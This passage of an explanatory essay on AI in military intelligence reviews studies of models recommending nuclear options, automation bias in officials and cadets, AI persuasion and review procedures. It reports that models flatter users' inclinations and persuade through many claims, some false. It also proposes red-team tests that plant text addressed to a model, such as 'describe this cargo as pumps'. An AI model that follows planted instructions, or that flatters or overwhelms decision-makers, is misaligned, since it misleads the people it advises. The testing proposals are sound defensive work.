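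In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses were threats. When given the same crisis prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of prompts. On 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An admiral who asks only once can't tell from the answer that the next one might be different.

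The models' recommendations also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than people.

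An agency could ask its own system the same question several times and show the leader the range of answers. That would reveal instability, but consistent answers would not mean the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

### An enemy who wants the system to fail

Ordinary error rates are measured on cases that nobody chose to fool the model, but an enemy will look for the model's weaknesses and exploit them. If a detector misses only launchers under one kind of netting, the error may affect just 1 percent of the test images. An enemy who discovers it can put that netting on every launcher.

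The enemy could also send false radio messages, alter data in an agency's files or corrupt an AI system's training data. In August 2026, Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* quoted Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, as saying the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents. A military counter-intelligence official told the same outlet that every source of information would become "increasingly suspect".

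Neither a provenance check nor a second model that read the same message would expose a lie by the naval officer. Comparing the message with a different kind of evidence, such as satellite images or shipping records, would be more useful because the enemy would have to falsify those as well.

One team of testers could insert forged messages into a copy of the agency's files while another counted how often the system changed its conclusion and how often it pointed out a conflict with other evidence. They should also plant text addressed to the model, such as "describe this cargo as pumps", because a model can mistake words in a document for instructions from its user. The files should also include some true but surprising messages, because a system that dismissed everything unusual would pass a test made up only of lies but would miss the first evidence of a real attack.

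These tests cover only the tricks the testers think of. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer quoted by Bajak, compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. A patient enemy could also behave predictably for months while the system built an excellent forecasting record, and then change its behaviour.

### Why classified work hides the results

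Testing a system before use is easier than finding out how it performs afterwards, because intelligence agencies often never learn whether its assessments were correct. If the navy lets a suspect freighter go, nobody may ever look inside its crates. If a warning leads a commander to put air defences on alert and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the alert may have deterred the enemy.

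Agencies also investigate mainly what the system flags, so they learn much more about false alarms than about misses. In the example with a million ships, the detector missed five that were carrying weapons parts, which are among the nearly 990,000 ships it did not flag. If the navy searched 1,000 of those at random, it would almost certainly find nothing and could easily conclude that the detector misses nothing. It would have to search nearly 200,000 to expect to find one.

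Secrecy makes this worse by separating the people who know the outcome from those who need it. An officer may learn from an agent that the crates held pumps, but not be allowed to tell the engineers who run the model. The supplier may not see the question or the answer, as was the case with Anthropic and the Pentagon. The agency may also replace the model before collecting enough outcomes to judge it, and the new version may make different mistakes.

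*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI and intelligence from public sources, found that researchers often treated drafting a report as equivalent to producing verified intelligence. None of the papers it covered measured whether people made faster or more accurate decisions with AI-assisted intelligence.

Agencies could recover some of the missing feedback by recording every forecast with its probability, model version and sources before the outcome is known, and giving a small cleared team access to whatever the agency later learns. They could also add invented manifests with known answers to the system's daily work, keeping them clearly separate from real reporting so that no commander receives a report of invented cargo. Within months, these steps could give an agency useful error rates for reading cargo lists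 and predicting routine ship movements. Error rates for predicting surprise attacks would take far longer because there are so few attacks to score.

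## Whether officials and reviewers catch an AI's errors

A false finding does little harm if somebody notices it before anyone acts. People who support sending AI reports directly to commanders rely on the commander to notice, while those who want a named analyst involved rely on the analyst. Even a system that has passed outside tests will produce some false reports. Experiments give some idea of how well people catch these errors, but few have tested people who work in defence or intelligence.

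Readers over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers, often because of automation bias, and under-rely on it when they reject its right answers, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. Crews had got used to leaving the system on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of under-reliance from 1988 when, by its account, the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that answer and shot the plane down.

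### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Russia and China they surveyed only city residents. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

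The main measure was how often people changed their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least AI background changed theirs about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The measure of background combined a short quiz, experience with programming and AI products, and how much people had heard about AI. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, that a little knowledge makes them overconfident in it, and that more knowledge makes them careful again.

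Some of the people who changed their answers were correcting mistakes, since the advice was right about half the time. The curve is therefore better evidence of how much people relied on the AI than of how often it misled them. AI background and the other factors in the statistical model explained very little of the variation in who changed an answer. Only 25 of the 9,000 people got both quiz questions right, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

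Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the military here, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and nobody yet has decades of experience with AI. That argument is reasonable for someone who labels aircraft on a screen, but less convincing for a minister reading a page of analysis, who has more time, a staff to consult and perhaps a policy to defend.

### Cadets at West Point

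Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

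This result weakens the earlier argument that the public can stand in for the military. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. A difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the public had answered in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

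The researchers also reported that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI 44.4 percent of the time and the public 45.1 percent, and concluded that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. Those figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, 1,180 in total, and the AI gave advice in about 44 percent of these, or roughly 520. The cadets' reported rate covers 516 rounds, nearly all of those with advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

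The experiment could not test whether people notice what an AI fails to report, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for intelligence work. At Minab, some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, so the lack of a warning may have reassured them.

Better models may also make readers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a model gets 10 reports in 100 wrong and a reader catches half of them, so five wrong reports reach the commander. If a new version gets only two wrong, but the reader has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten, an average of 1.8 wrong reports reach the commander. The commander is better off, but almost entirely because the model makes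 fewer errors. An agency that assumed its reader still caught half of them would expect only one wrong report to get through.

### Different ways to count misplaced trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance on AI as being able to tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice therefore both count as mistakes. Researchers measure appropriate reliance in different ways, which can give different results for the same behaviour.

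*From Text to Trust* (2025) counted participants as over-relying on the AI whenever their decision matched its wrong one, regardless of what they had thought beforehand. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looked only at cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI.

| Study | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | Did not change an answer after right advice |
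| *From Text to Trust* | Decision matched a wrong AI decision | Decision differed from a right AI decision |
| *Adjust for Trust* | Disagreed at first, then switched to a wrong AI answer | Disagreed at first, then did not switch to a right AI answer |

Suppose an analyst reads the freighter's manifest, mistakes pumps for centrifuge parts, and then sees the same conclusion in the model's output. *From Text to Trust* would count this as over-reliance, but *Adjust for Trust* would not, because the model did not change the analyst's mind. The broader measure is better for finding out how many false findings an agency's staff miss, and the narrower one for learning how much the AI influences them.

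In the aircraft test and in *Adjust for Trust*, people also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An official who opens a finished report sees the conclusion first and may never form an independent view. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much officials over-rely on AI at work.

### Sixteen British officials in an exercise

CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, studied people much closer to the real readers of intelligence. Between June 2023 and January 2024, its researchers reviewed earlier work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other government officials. They then ran an exercise for 16 senior officials from across the British government, using a fictional threat to an election and made-up results from a plausible AI system that sorted material into categories.

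The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They thought its findings could justify further investigation, but not high-stakes action without other evidence. Participants with technical knowledge led the conversation and left some others out. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident making any decision.

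The false report on the Chinese ship, by contrast, set a military operation in motion. The British officials may have been more cautious because they knew they were reading an AI's findings and had a technical expert in the room. The ship report looked like any other intelligence report, and nobody has said publicly whether its readers knew about the chatbot.

The exercise does not show whether the officials' caution was justified, because it did not measure how often they accepted or rejected findings that were true. CETaS also warned that people may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. It expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar in daily life. Familiarity would be a bad reason to ask for less, since using a chatbot to plan holidays teaches an official nothing about how well another system interprets intercepts.

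CETaS made six recommendations. It asked Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to write standard wording for doubts about AI and to decide when a report must mention AI. Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. The Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need. Senior officials should have access to basic briefings on AI, and to a short optional briefing from an expert just before a high-stakes meeting that depends on AI. The government should set up a formal programme to accredit AI systems for intelligence work.

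It is hard to tell how far British agencies have followed this advice. The standards the Professional Head published in 2025 do not mention AI, so they lack the wording CETaS asked for, but separate or classified guidance may include it. The optional briefing has a weakness if the curve in the nine-country study is right, because officials who know a little about AI may be the most likely both to trust it too much and to skip the briefing.

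### Text that feels like understanding

In June 2026, a researcher at National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that fluent AI text can create an illusion of understanding. A coherent, confident explanation resembles the work of someone who knows the subject, so analysts may believe they understand it too and pass that belief on to their readers. The researcher also argued that a model influences how analysts frame a problem, which shapes the analysis before anyone reaches a conclusion. Junior analysts may learn less if they turn to a model for the discussions they used to have with a mentor.

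The article's evidence for all this is indirect. It draws on a theory that thinking takes place across people and their tools, an earlier study of intelligence work as a social process, and a paper about AI and social media which argues that generated text can create such illusions. It reports no experiment with analysts and no case of an analyst being misled in this way. Its claims about overconfidence and mentoring are therefore plausible conjecture. Its warning that models will push analysts towards mainstream interpretations is also conjecture, but there is some reason to take it seriously because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

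The article proposes that analysts record which parts of a product came from AI and what prompts they used, and that agencies review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. These proposals would help to test the conjecture, because an agency could use the records to compare how often reviewers corrected passages written by people and by models.

In a study of political persuasion, members of the public felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

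### An adviser that persuades

That finding comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering almost 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Participants usually rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again.

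In one experiment, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters were still less persuasive after the same AI coached them. In another experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

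The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether a participant suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

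This is dangerous in an adviser, who should leave the leader about as confident as the evidence justifies. An admiral who asks whether to board the freighter could receive dozens of claims in a few seconds and become more certain with each one, including the false ones. A human briefer can also be wrong and persuasive, but speaks slowly enough for someone to interrupt.

The results don't transfer directly to intelligence. The researchers told the AI to persuade, which an agency would not normally do, although an official who wants approval for an operation might ask a model for the strongest case for it. The participants were members of the public discussing policies, and an admiral's staff would know much more about ships. Knowledge may help only a little, though, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew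 less.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though this decline matters less for a leader who has to decide within the hour.

Other experiments found weaker effects when AI gave advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. The result may differ from that of the fundraising experiment because the fundraising AI had instructions to raise money for a particular charity. It also suggests that satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge an adviser's influence, since people can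 trust one adviser more than another without acting differently.

A chatbot may also lean towards what the official already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 1,500 people on a wide range of choices and found that an ordinary model framed its advice in favour of their first inclination in all 30 tasks. The conversations still made choices less polarised on average, so flattering advice can apparently contain information that moderates a decision. But an admiral who already wants to board a ship may notice mainly the agreement.

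### Labels, confidence and explanations

There is little evidence that labels such as the NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" make readers more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. An official interviewed by CETaS warned that details about a particular tool could instead lead readers to give it more weight than other sources.

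The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had set right and wrong answers at random, which the cadets could not have known. The result shows that a claim of thorough testing increases trust whether or not the system deserves it, so an agency should give the actual error rate for the task.

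In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people how confident the AI was significantly improved how well they relied on it, though they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. The benefit depends on the stated confidence being accurate, and the result may not apply to intelligence analysts. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States wrote that it remained unclear how analysts use such information, and its *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) proposes research on the question.

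CETaS suggests that analysts combine a model's accuracy and its past consistency into one confidence rating, and use that rating to choose the wording of the report. A minister would then not have to read a page of statistics. But the minister could not tell from a single "probably" whether the doubt comes from a blurred image or an unreliable model, and a new image would resolve only the first.

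Explanations have done less well. Written explanations made no significant difference in *Engaging with AI*. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis to an AI's recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs get people to check the output for themselves, while some explanations can increase misplaced trust. The persuasion results suggest that this happens because an explanation adds more claims, which can also persuade people.

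Readers can use an AI's sources, unlike its explanations, to find errors. If an AI reports that a shipment is probably centrifuge parts, a paragraph explaining why makes the conclusion seem more reasonable, but a link to the manifest lets the reader see that it says "pumps". The link helps only if somebody opens it, which is a good reason for release software to require that step.

### Delay and training

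Some systems use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own judgement first. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, although participants rated the experience less favourably. It adds that such measures take time and effort and may lead people to reject useful help.

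A pause alone may achieve little. The limited AI in the persuasion study was slower, but it also wrote much less, so the result does not show which change reduced its influence. An admiral who waits ten minutes with the same page gains no new evidence. The delay is more useful if the admiral first has to write down what the crates might contain, or if an analyst uses the ten minutes to open the manifest.

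Training looks promising, but the evidence is weak. The cadets had more training than the public and made fewer errors, but they also differed in other ways, and there was no group of untrained cadets to compare them with. The nine-country study is a reason to be careful with short courses, because people with a little knowledge relied on AI more than those with almost none. However, it compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

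An agency could get better evidence by testing its own staff. It could train half of a group of analysts, give everyone the same set of AI reports with some planted errors, and count both the false reports they accept and the true ones they reject. If it counted only the false reports accepted, a course that taught people to reject everything would look successful. The reports should also leave out some important facts, to test whether analysts notice omissions, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

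### Reviewers who see only the finished report

Adding another reviewer, as agencies often do after a mistake, helps little if that reviewer sees only the finished report, because a well-written false report looks much like a true one. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* lists "checking that confirms only plausibility" among the ways oversight fails. A reviewer could have approved the format and wording of the Chinese ship report without learning that the underlying intelligence did not support it.

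Suppose that 90 percent of a model's reports are true, and that a reviewer who reads only the text approves 95 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones. An approved report then has a 90.5 percent chance of being true, barely higher than before the review. Approval by three such reviewers would raise the chance to only about 91 percent, even if they judged independently. A single reviewer who also read the sources, and approved 95 percent of the true reports but only 20 percent of the false ones, would raise it to nearly 98 percent.

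Requiring extra signatures on a report can do harm. An analyst may check less carefully because an editor will read the report, while the editor assumes that the analyst has read the intercepts. An admiral who sees both approvals then reasonably assumes that two people examined the evidence.

It is better to give a second reader the question and the original documents but not the AI's answer. This reader writes a short conclusion, and someone compares it with the model's. If one conclusion is pumps and the other is centrifuge parts, they recheck the manifest before the report leaves the office. The experiments described here did not test this arrangement, but it would stop the model's wording from influencing the second reader. Stanislav Petrov had a similar advantage in 1983 because ground radar gave him evidence independent of the satellites.

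The second reader also needs to run some searches independently and check the wording of the question. Otherwise the reader and the model could miss the same document or accept the same false assumption.

This roughly doubles the reading, so an agency could not do it for every report. The agency could require it for any report that might lead to armed action and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how often the ordinary reviewers approved something that a fresh reader of the same documents would not.
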